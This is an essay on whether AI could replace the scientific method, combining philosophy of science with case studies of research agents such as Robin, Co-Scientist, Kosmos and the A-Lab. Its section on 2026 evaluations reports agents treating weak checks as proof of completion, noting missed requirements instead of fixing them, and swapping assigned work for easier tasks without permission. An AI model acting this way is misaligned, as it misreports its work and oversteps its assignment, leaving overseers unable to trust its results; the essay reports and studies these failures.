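# Whether AI could replace the scientific method, and what that would mean for the oversight of science

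## The scientific method and what it would mean to replace it

The scientific method is the shared practice of proposing claims, testing them by observation, experiment or proof, and opening them to criticism by others. Geologists, particle physicists and number theorists work in very different ways, and philosophers have argued for most of a century over what their work has in common. Since about 2000, some philosophers, scientists and writers have suggested that machines, or minds unlike human ones, could take over this practice or make it unnecessary.

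The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could replace the scientific method is more plausible than it was. AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins, design physics experiments and prove theorems. Several groups have built research agents, AI systems that with some autonomy carry out several stages of research, such as reading, proposing hypotheses, running analyses and writing up. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of this work, argues that the scientist's role can then shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

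Replacing the scientific method with AI would affect oversight, which here means how people check scientific claims, answer for them, and direct research. A journal referee or drug regulator who cannot follow how a machine reached a result needs some other basis for deciding whether to rely on it. How new this situation is depends on what the scientific method was before AI and which part of it the machine is supposed to replace.

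### Four accounts of the method

Karl Popper gave the best-known account of the scientific method in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. He argued that scientists cannot prove general laws but can refute them, since one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans have been seen. Scientists should therefore propose bold conjectures, derive predictions that could turn out false, and try hard to refute the conjectures. On this view, a claim that fits every possible observation is not scientific, and a theory that has survived severe tests is still a conjecture that a later test could refute.

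A prediction never follows from one theory alone, so when a prediction fails, scientists cannot work out by logic alone which of their assumptions to give up. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers looked for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. It did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. To deal with this problem, Popper proposed a rule that scientists may rescue a theory only by adding something they can test separately, as they could with Neptune.

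Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, thought this misdescribed what scientists do most of the time. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he held that a mature field works within a paradigm, a shared stock of theories, instruments, standards and model solutions that students learn by working through examples. In "normal science", researchers solve puzzles inside the paradigm, and a failed prediction usually counts against the researcher. A field enters a crisis only when failures pile up, and it sometimes then adopts a new paradigm. The old and new paradigms are partly "incommensurable", meaning they lack a neutral common measure, because key words have changed meaning. Before Copernicus, for example, the word "planet" covered the Sun but not the Earth. Kuhn did not think the choice between paradigms was irrational. Scientists on both sides care about accuracy, consistency,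 scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but no formula determines how much weight to give each.

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists have broken every proposed rule of method at some time, and that science has sometimes advanced because they did. His main example was Galileo, who argued that the Earth moves even though a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot rather than behind it, which seemed to show that the Earth is still. Galileo relied partly on a telescope whose workings he could not fully explain. If Feyerabend is right, there is no single procedure to replace, so the phrase "replacing the scientific method" is slightly confused.

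Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions. People are bad at seeing their own assumptions, but critics who do not share them can see them. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities rather than individuals, and as a matter of degree. An objective community has recognised places for criticism, shared standards, a habit of changing its views in response to criticism, and a fair hearing for all qualified members. Of the accounts discussed here, hers gives the most weight to other people, and AI poses the greatest challenge to it.

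### Discovery and justification

Philosophers distinguish how someone arrives at an idea (discovery) from the grounds on which others accept it (justification). Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction its usual names in 1938. A standard example is August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a closed ring. Twenty-five years later, at a celebration in his honour, he said the idea had come to him while he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail.

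Chemists accepted Kekulé's benzene ring because they could check its consequences, not because of his dream about a snake. If the six positions on the ring are equivalent, replacing one hydrogen atom with another atom, such as bromine, should always give the same compound, and replacing two should give exactly three different compounds. Chemists found three. In 1874 Wilhelm Körner worked out which was which by adding a third bromine to each and counting the products. One of the three yields two new compounds, another yields three, and the last yields one. Kekulé had originally drawn the ring with alternating single and double bonds, but Albert Ladenburg pointed out that this implied a fourth two-bromine compound, which nobody could find. In 1872 Kekulé revised the theory so that the bonds rapidly change places. In 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the ring in a close relative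 of benzene is a flat hexagon.

Some historians of chemistry suspect that Kekulé made up the dream that he said gave him the idea for benzene's ring structure. The justification for that structure would stand whether the idea came from a dream, a rival's notebook or a computer.

The separation is not complete, though, because where an idea came from can be evidence if the source has a track record. A chemist gives more time to a colleague who has been right before, and an astronomer believes a reading because it came from a well-tested instrument. The case for replacing the scientific method relies heavily on this kind of evidence.

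### From a story in Nature to "alien science"

The idea entered the scientific press as fiction, in Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table" (Nature, 2000). The narrator edits a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, do all the new science and share it by "digital neural transfer", which unaltered humans cannot use. Journals print translations that baffle even the ablest human readers. Human scientists have turned to interpretation. They decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them, and study metahuman laboratories from a distance.

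The story contains no AI, and it keeps more of ordinary science than its later reputation suggests. The narrator says that experiments have validated one human decipherment of metahuman genetics, so people in this world still propose interpretations and test them. He adds that humans may notice applications that metahumans overlook.

Later authors applied the story to machines. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, believe that science is on the verge of such a world; Mario Krenn leads a group that uses algorithms to design physics experiments. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) rejects the scenario because it holds that science is the art of explaining nature to humans, and that there is therefore "no science beyond our language". This reply succeeds only by definition. If machines produced working drugs by means that nobody understood, doctors would still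 have to decide whether to prescribe them, even if we declined to call it science.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys had meanwhile developed the idea more carefully. *Extending Ourselves* (Humphreys 2004) compared computational methods with scientific instruments, since telescopes extended what people can observe and simulations extend what they can calculate. It argued that human abilities are no longer the final standard of what is correct. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) then distinguished a "hybrid scenario", in which machines carry out at least part of science and humans have to deal with the results, from an "automated scenario", in which science is completely automated. Hybrid science has to represent the world with models and displays that suit both the computer and its human users, whereas an automated science could ignore human limits on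 memory, speed and imagination.

Humphreys found the automated scenario philosophically more interesting but confined his paper to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. The hybrid scenario creates what he called the "anthropocentric predicament", in which people have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. One source of the predicament is epistemic opacity, meaning that a person does not know all the steps that matter to whether a result is right. Humphreys was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that computer simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. Their objection has some force, since nobody in a large collaboration follows every step of its work either, and science adapted to that long ago. Humphreys granted the parallel but held that the cause is different, because no group of people,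 however they divide the labour, could in practice reproduce what the computer does.

How far this displaces people is still disputed. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) considers Humphreys the only author with a precise account of how machine learning undermines scientists' control, but argues that the account is too pessimistic because Humphreys neglects other important parts of these systems over which scientists keep meaningful control.

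A blunter version reached a wide public in the same year as Humphreys's paper. In *The End of Theory*, an essay in Wired magazine, Anderson (2008) argued that correlations in enough data can replace models, and the subtitle declared that the flood of data had made the scientific method obsolete. The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Three days later, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a rebuttal, *The End of Theory?* (2008), which called the essay a new low point for the magazine. Humphreys had asked what happens when machines carry out scientific methods. Anderson went further and claimed that scientists could stop using one of those methods, hypothesis testing.

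The most recent form of the claim comes from people who want to automate science. In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) describe a loop in which a system observes, forms hypotheses, runs experiments in an automated laboratory, rejects or validates its assumptions, and begins again. They are motivated partly by the failings of human scientists, who cherry-pick data, favour what they already believe and neglect replication, and they hope a closed loop could avoid these habits. People would guide the system at first, then let it explore regions "that may never be reachable by human scientists". They also want the system to find transparent laws, and suggest that another AI might translate its results for people. Going beyond human reach is in tension with transparency, and the proposal does not settle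 which should take priority. The University of Oxford's *Generative closed-loop AI*, a short summary of the paper, describes the prospect as an "epistemological rupture" that would shift people's role to deciding when to trust the machine and when to challenge it.

King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (April 2026) describes a new review led by Hector Zenil, who works at the university. The notice uses the phrase "alien science" for models, explanations or discoveries that work in practice but are difficult for people to understand, and Zenil compares the situation to the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence. He also predicts systems that do science "without a scientist in the loop", although according to the notice the reviewers consider collaboration between humans and machines both the most realistic outcome and the desirable one. Whether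 science is hard to understand is a separate question from whether a scientist is involved, and much of the excitement about alien science comes from confusing the two.

### Four claims under one heading

People who say that AI will replace the scientific method may mean any of these:

(a) Hypotheses come from a non-human source.

(b) Machines state results in concepts that people lack.

(c) Testing gives way to some other ground for accepting a result.

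(d) Machines, not people, judge results and choose the questions.

Getting hypotheses from a non-human source does not replace the scientific method. The clearest example is Kekulé, who said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake. Popper said that the logic of science is not concerned with how a scientist comes by an idea. The people building AI systems for science seem to agree. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), Krenn hopes for a system that would come up with new ideas and ways to test them.

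The number of hypotheses an AI system can generate creates one complication. Suppose a system generates 10,000 hypotheses, all of them false, and checks each against data with a test that wrongly passes one false hypothesis in twenty. About 500 will pass, and anyone who sees only those will think the system is very good at finding true hypotheses. Statisticians can correct for this by setting stricter thresholds and retesting the survivors on fresh data, but these remedies require a record of how many hypotheses failed. Scientists who get hypotheses from a machine would therefore still test them, but they would have to report more about how the hypotheses were found than Kekulé had to.

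Results expressed in unfamiliar concepts are a harder case, and the accounts of method disagree about them. In 2017 Krenn's group found that a computer-designed experiment contained a new way to generate entangled photons (particles of light whose properties are linked). After some weeks of study, the researchers understood the idea and could use it elsewhere. In a later project, a system produced more than a dozen designs for detectors of gravitational waves (minute ripples in space). In theory, these designs are more sensitive than those of human experts. Krenn and Champion report that the researchers could compute by hand and with software how the designs would perform, but after half a year they still did not understand why they worked.

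Popper would accept this as science, because the designs make predictions that can fail. For Kuhn, revolutions consist of new concepts, and Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* borrows his picture to suggest that AI could shorten a change of concepts from generations to years or months, with people struggling to keep up. But Kuhn's revolutions ended with a community of people who had learned the new language. Longino's is the account under which such results would damage the method, because critics can check whether a detector design performs as computed but cannot question the assumptions behind an idea they do not grasp. The method would therefore lose informed criticism unless somebody learned the concepts or some other critic stepped in.

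This is less than a collapse, because a drug can still be tested in patients whether a person or an AI proposed it. An Asimov Press essay gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although nobody fully understands how it works. Metformin came from a long series of human efforts, from herbal medicine through purification and animal studies to clinical trials, and the essay says AI-generated science may not follow that pattern. If it doesn't, people would lose the earlier work that helped them decide which trials were worth running and which side effects to watch for.

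Accepting claims on some basis other than testing would replace the scientific method outright, but it is hard to find anyone who supports this once the details are spelled out. A common analogy is chess, where grandmasters follow the advice of engines whose moves they cannot explain. They have reason to trust the engines, which consistently beat people in games with fixed rules and undisputed scores. These games test the source of the advice instead of each move, much as scientists calibrate a thermometer and then rely on its readings.

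The boldest proposal for a machine-made method also relies on trial and error. Krenn and Champion suggest that researchers could write down rules of science as policies (ways to generate hypotheses, overthrow theories and design experiments), let systems apply them in simulated worlds, and keep the policies that lead to the best discoveries there. This could produce ways of inquiring that no human has used, though Krenn and Champion worry that policies could learn to game the measure of success. If anyone really defends the claim that AI could replace the scientific method, it is those who side with Anderson, and their case depends on whether a tested prediction can take the place of a tested theory.

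The remaining claim is that machines will judge results and choose the questions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a research system with "no direct human analogue", in which specialised agents generate and criticise hypotheses, virtual research councils allocate resources, and automated laboratories carry out decisive experiments. This system would still follow the scientific method, but people would no longer fill most of the roles.

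Popper could have accepted scientific knowledge that no human reads. In a late essay he argued that a table of logarithms printed by a computer would contain objective knowledge even if nobody ever read it. Humphreys mentions the essay as one of the few exceptions to philosophy's focus on humans, but sets it aside as too abstract for his purpose. Longino's conditions for a critical community are more demanding. A thousand agents that run on copies of one model may criticise each other at length and still share the background assumptions that criticism is supposed to expose. Whether a population of machines could be diverse enough to count as a critical community is an open question, and answering it would require evidence about how their errors overlap.

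Accounts of how science tests answers do not cover how it chooses questions. Logic cannot settle whether malaria deserves more work than baldness. In *More-than-human science*, an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Brandon Boesch expects that AI might pursue questions that human scientists have no incentive to ask. Krenn and Champion would keep people in charge of setting directions and allocating resources, since these decisions also depend on ethics and on what a society needs. They add that AI systems may leave some areas unexplored because of biases nobody has noticed. If people gave up both choosing questions and judging answers, the scientific method could continue to work well while public oversight of it ended. The claim that AI would change only who does the work may therefore matter more to people outside the laboratory than claims about alien concepts.

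### The argument for replacement

The strongest case that AI makes the old method unnecessary combines Humphreys's point about opacity with the record of systems that work. The argument is as follows.

1. AI systems will reach scientific results by routes that people cannot follow.
2. Many of these results will be reliable.
3. People can establish that the results are reliable without following the route.
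4. So inquiry no longer needs human-style testing and explanation.

The premises are fairly well supported. Simulations have fit the description in premise 1 for decades, and Krenn's detectors add a case in which even the finished product is hard to understand. Premise 2 is supported by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The detector designs also support premise 3, since tools that do not depend on the algorithm can verify what it proposes.

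Ratti splits scientists' control over a method into two conditions. "Tracking" holds when the method's behavior follows the standards of the field, and "tracing" holds when at least one scientist understands how the outcome came about. Biologists have both in a routine laboratory technique such as copying DNA. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that scientists can have tracking without tracing. This is true where a good independent check exists, but it leaves open how people come to have one. Ratti describes image classifiers that sort scans into cancer and non-cancer by using stray non-medical information in the picture. Such a classifier scores very well on images that contain the same information. To catch the problem, somebody has to test it on images without that information, and they will think to do that only if they already have some suspicion about how it reaches its answers.

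Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion does not follow, and the word "human-style" hides the gap. If it means the kind of testing scientists now do, the argument undermines itself, because the way to establish reliability without knowing how a system reached its results is to test those results. Premise 3 therefore relies on the practice that is supposed to be unnecessary. The premises support a more modest conclusion, that people may accept a result without knowing how the system reached it where an independent check exists. This applies the old separation of discovery from justification to machines.

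A system's overall accuracy also does not establish that any given result is right. Suppose that 95 in every 100 of its results are right, that errors are independent, and that nobody can tell which results are wrong. That may be good enough for a single low-stakes use. But if a line of research rests on 20 such results, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36% (0.95^20). Because scientists build on one another's findings, they need to test the particular claims that other work depends on, even if the system is usually right.

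The argument concludes that science could drop explanation, but none of its premises mention explanation. It needs the further assumption that explanation is worth having only as a means to reliable results. Many scientists would deny this. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment and every chemical reaction, and say that scientists would still want to know how it did so. *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024) holds that in basic science the value of human understanding may outweigh the predictive power of AI. The complaint is older than current AI. In his review of *Extending Ourselves*, the philosopher Paul Thagard suspected that Humphreys had underrated explanation relative to prediction, even in physics.

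A defender can fall back on the other meaning of "human-style" and say that testing will continue but machines will do it. This position, which is Humphreys's automated scenario, is coherent. But it requires a different third premise, that machines can establish the reliability of results when people cannot. It also changes the conclusion from the end of a method to a transfer of authority. Someone would then have to check whether the machines' assessments are reliable, with the same limited means that made the original results hard to check. *Automating the Practice of Science* describes a "paradox of automation" in which people intervene less often as systems improve, but each intervention matters more. In a fully automated science, the people making those interventions would have long since stopped doing the work themselves.

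## What AI research systems do today

Automated science is older than current AI. *The more you automate, the less you see* recounts how Ross King's group built a "Robot Scientist", named Adam, that formed and tested hypotheses to work out what certain yeast genes do. Today's research agents run on large language models, programs that learn to write and reason from vast amounts of text. Two of the best known are Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, and Google's Co-Scientist, both published in Nature on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia, both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. Whether such systems depart from the scientific method or only carry it out faster depends on what the machine does at each stage and what it leaves to people.

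### One turn of Robin's cycle

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin, an AI research system, to look for a drug to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. People chose the disease and typed in its name.

Robin began by writing general questions about the disease and passing them to Crow, a component that searches and summarises papers. It then drew on 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on it. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris. A drug that made these cells swallow more might treat the disease.

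To find such a drug, Robin drew on about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing candidates. Another component, Falcon, wrote a report on each, and a language model acting as a judge ranked them. Experts had earlier compared pairs of Robin's candidates, and a second model had turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance. When shown the same pair twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, and the experts 61%. The judge was more consistent than the experts but not necessarily better, since it could have consistently preferred the worse drug.

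People did all the laboratory work. They tested the top five candidates and changed the experiment as they went. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of photoreceptors, but the team used fluorescent beads because those were available. Robin writes outlines of experiments, which a person still has to turn into a protocol.

The scientists then uploaded their measurements and told Robin what kind of analysis they wanted. A third component, Finch, wrote and ran the code. Finch's analysis varies from run to run, for instance in which cells it excludes, so Robin can launch ten runs on the same data and look for a consensus. Finch also relies heavily on experts to write its instructions.

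The last step was revision. One of the five candidates, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin recommended measuring which genes the drug switches on, and Finch's analysis showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also proposed a second round of drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

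Finch calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold over untreated cells. A human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Both found an increase, so the drug is still worth studying, but Finch's estimate was more than four times as large. The cause of the gap is unclear. Ghareeb and colleagues say the methods were similar, except that the human also subtracted background signal, which they describe as minimal. Running Finch ten times would not necessarily expose an error of this kind, because all ten runs could contain it.

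Robin's idea was also close to existing work. When the team looked for its origin, they found a single paper in Robin's literature search showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish human cells of this type to swallow more. Silvia Finnemann, a biologist who co-wrote a 2021 paper on ROCK inhibition in the same cells, is a co-author of the Nature version. But according to the team, nobody had suggested using ROCK inhibitors in this way against the dry form of the disease. In The Scientist's article *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team acknowledged that this was no "move 37", the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished professional players.

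The claims became more modest between the 2025 preprint and publication. The preprint claimed "a novel treatment" and the automation of "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". The abstract in Nature, under the title *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, describes promising candidates and claims to automate hypothesis generation and data analysis. It adds a second drug, KL001, and specifies that the evidence for both drugs comes from cells in a dish. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), FutureHouse's own account, mentions further validation in primary human cells, which come directly from donors. Ripasudil would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials for this disease.

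According to the methods section, Robin's developers noticed that it almost always called its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent with a fixed script. Robin's cycle therefore follows an order that people wrote, which is directly relevant to whether Robin has a method of its own.

### Co-Scientist and the choice of what to test

Co-Scientist focuses more on hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents, all based on Google's Gemini model, that take a research goal in plain language and return ranked hypotheses with proposed experiments. One agent generates ideas, another reviews them using web searches, a third stages debates comparing them, and a fourth refines them. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, which rises when it wins a debate and falls when it loses.

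As Co-Scientist spent more time computing on 203 research goals, it rated its later hypotheses above its earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are not based on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an expected average of 2.5. The team warns that the sample is too small for reliable conclusions.

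Laboratory tests are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. All three already had some preclinical evidence. Binimetinib, the most potent, had also shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial in patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no such evidence. Experts picked the top three, and one, a compound called KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells.

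KIRA6's potency varied widely between cell lines. Potency is usually measured by the concentration that halves cell survival, so a lower figure means a more potent compound. This was 10 nanomolar for one leukaemia line and 180 for a non-leukaemia control, an 18-fold difference that the team emphasises. But it was 870 and 1,750 for two of the other three leukaemia lines, so KIRA6 was much less potent against them than against the control. The compound might suit one kind of leukaemia, but it is far from a general treatment.

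It is hard to say how much of the success rate is due to Co-Scientist. Oncologists used their own knowledge of the disease to narrow 30 candidates to five, three of which were hits. That result would be more informative if it were compared with the hit rate of drugs the same oncologists had picked without the system. In a separate project on liver fibrosis, experts chose three of the system's suggested targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers.

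The most striking test involved no such selection. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria and carry antibiotic resistance with them. They gave Co-Scientist the question and minimal background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed, that the DNA spreads by using tails from many different viruses. However, the researchers already knew that the question had a good answer, and finding such a question is a large part of research.

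### How often the systems are right

Individual successes are weak evidence of how often a system is wrong. *Kosmos* (2025) introduced a later agent from some of Robin's developers and included a test of its accuracy. The agent, also called Kosmos, runs many literature searches and data analyses in parallel and writes reports in which each claim can be traced to its source. Outside scientists judged whether each statement in a sample from these reports was supported or refuted. They rated about 79% of the statements as supported overall, but fewer than 60% of those that interpreted results.

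The procedure may have raised Kosmos's scores slightly. When an expert was unsure because a statement was malformed or lacked information, the team clarified it and asked again, which is help that a reader of the original report would not have had. A report can also draw a poor conclusion from true statements, so the low score for interpretation matters more than the average.

Checking whole projects is harder, because agents may have read the answers to published questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tackles the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's own authors grade the result. The study used two machine-learning papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents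 did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results.

Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge answers that differ from theirs harshly. But a larger study supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems with detailed instructions, no time limit and up to five retries. All 105 submissions were incomplete or fell short of the standard the scientists had set. The researchers examined how the agents had produced 64 of them and found three recurring faults. Agents accepted weak checks as proof that they had finished, wrote notes about requirements they had missed instead of fixing the problem, and swapped the assigned work for something easier without permission.

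The results of Robin and Co-Scientist are consistent with these failures because people designed those projects so that each step had a clear output, then chose which outputs to pursue. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to judge their own progress. Both evaluations are from 2026, so outdated models do not explain the failures, though better models could soon overcome them.

### What agents do when the evidence turns against them

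Popper thought the most important part of science is what people do after a prediction fails. Several studies in 2026 focused on this stage.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives examples from agents' records of their own work. One agent, which had to identify a molecule, proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway. Another retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. A third mistook a directory for a file while running a simulation, attributed the errors that followed to the heating rate, and kept all six of its hypotheses through three failures.

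Examples like these could be unrepresentative. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) instead used a controlled experiment, in which researchers asked AI agents questions about biological data and altered the data. Harmless alterations, such as shuffling the order of cells and genes, changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the same question did. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models still received 77% of the credit, which suggests that they often relied on something other than the data. When the researchers reversed the evidence to favour a different answer, the agents often kept the original one.

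Most of the runs that kept the original answer included no mention of a conflict with the data, so a reader cannot tell whether the answer reflects a considered judgement or a fact the model memorised. Keeping the answer may have been reasonable in some of these runs. A biologist who sees data that contradict a well-established fact may reasonably suspect the data, as astronomers suspected an unseen planet before they doubted Newton, but the biologist would say so.

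*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) traces the fault to the lack of a habit that trained scientists have, which is to ask of any result, even a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. Language models can answer that question when prompted but do not reliably raise it unprompted. People don't naturally ask it either. In experiments in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason found that they tend to look for cases that confirm their guess. Scientists acquire the habit through years of working among critical colleagues, which is close to Longino's view that criticism is a community activity.

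Developers have tried to make AI agents revise their beliefs in response to evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent with only a planning tool moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to new hypotheses, without ever stating a belief and updating it. The researchers' protocol makes the agent record its confidence in each hypothesis and tie every change to a piece of evidence. People can audit this record, but the hypotheses the agent rated highly at the start tended to survive. The researchers accept that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them hard enough. *EvoSCM* (2026) makes an agent maintain several rival causal explanations and choose experiments for which they predict different results. It outperformed ordinary agents in all three domains its developers tried.

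These repairs suggest that the failure to revise is not permanent. They also add more of the traditional scientific method to the software, which is some evidence against the idea that AI is about to make that method obsolete.

### The A-Lab's new materials

An automated laboratory can do much more work than a chatbot before anyone notices a mistake. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic compounds. Software chose recipes by learning from the literature and from its own failures, then identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how atoms are arranged in a crystal. According to the abstract, the lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation.

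Chemists soon objected. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined the products one by one and concluded, for two main reasons, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software's fits to the diffraction patterns were unreliable, so it was often unclear what the lab had made. The predictions also assumed that each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably already known in disordered form.

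In a 2026 *Author Correction* in Nature, the A-Lab team conceded that its materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. It defended its identification of the materials, re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand and confirming 36 of the remaining 40 successes, with four inconclusive. Nature had reviewers assess the new analysis.

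The lab probably made most of what it set out to make, which is an achievement in automated chemistry, but the claim of discovery failed. Whether a compound is new to science depends on what other people have already made and on whether a slightly different arrangement of atoms counts as a different material. A furnace or diffractometer can't determine either of these. Specialists outside the project who knew the older compounds caught the problem.

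### Who discovered the enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) also claimed a novel discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents surveyed 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic says it narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside an odd-looking enzyme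 in a virus that infects bacteria, and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists then did laboratory tests, but nobody yet knows what the enzyme and the repeats do in the virus.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same systems for four years. He had first come across the enzymes in 2022, and he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had not published its findings, but he told the New York Times that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude while using it for his work (carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published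 work describing the system. Shortly before, a mathematician had raised a similar concern about a problem that OpenAI claimed to have solved.

Part of the dispute is about who made the discovery first, and Mestre has a strong case. The New York Times reviewed records that support his account of his work, and a bioengineer in California said he and others had known about the systems for years. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that a 2021 paper had already described an enzyme of this kind in one such virus, and a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic's contribution would then be recognising the repeats and linking them to the enzyme and a neighbouring gene, which Mestre says his group had also done more than a year earlier.

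Mestre told CNN that he cannot show that his work reached Claude. He now thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five example enzymes to start from, and the biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. However, Yoon and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and that parts of the underlying model respond specifically to repeated DNA. This is evidence about how the agent noticed the pattern, but it does not show who decided that the pattern was worth noticing, or rule out that something in training had made it look interesting.

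Outsiders could settle more of this if Anthropic released the full prompts and transcripts and let someone independent search the training data for Mestre's material. Until then, the safest description is that Claude found a system some specialists already knew about, in a search experts had set up. That is still useful, since Anthropic estimates that the same search would take an experienced scientist weeks to months by hand.

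### Whether this is still the scientific method

There is a strong case that these systems follow the same method as human scientists. They learn from papers that people wrote, and they divide their work into stages that any graduate student would recognise. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist mirrors the reasoning behind the scientific method. Its drug candidates counted as successes only after they had killed cells in a dish, and chemists judged the A-Lab's powders by the same standards they would apply to a colleague's. In the terms of the previous section, hypotheses now come from a non-human source, but the method is unchanged.

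The case for a deeper change rests on the scale of the search and on who filters the results. Ordinary software for searching genetic databases looks for features that someone specified in advance. Yoon and colleagues argue that agents can also notice anomalies nobody thought to specify, in far more data than people could read. Gustavo Sudre, a researcher at King's College London, called it "a real shift" that Claude had to use its own judgement about what was interesting. In Robin and Co-Scientist, a language model similarly ranks hypotheses before any person sees them. People still make the final choice, but from a shortlist, and they rarely learn what the model left out. If the model consistently ranks a certain kind of idea too low, nobody will run the experiment that would reveal the error.

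Scientists have handed some of their judgement to AI systems, but this falls well short of a new way of gaining knowledge. Its effects depend on whether checking can keep up. Agents read, code and propose ideas quickly, while the checks that exposed their mistakes were slow and came from people with long experience of the subject. The A-Lab made its compounds in 17 days, but more than two years passed before Nature corrected the paper.

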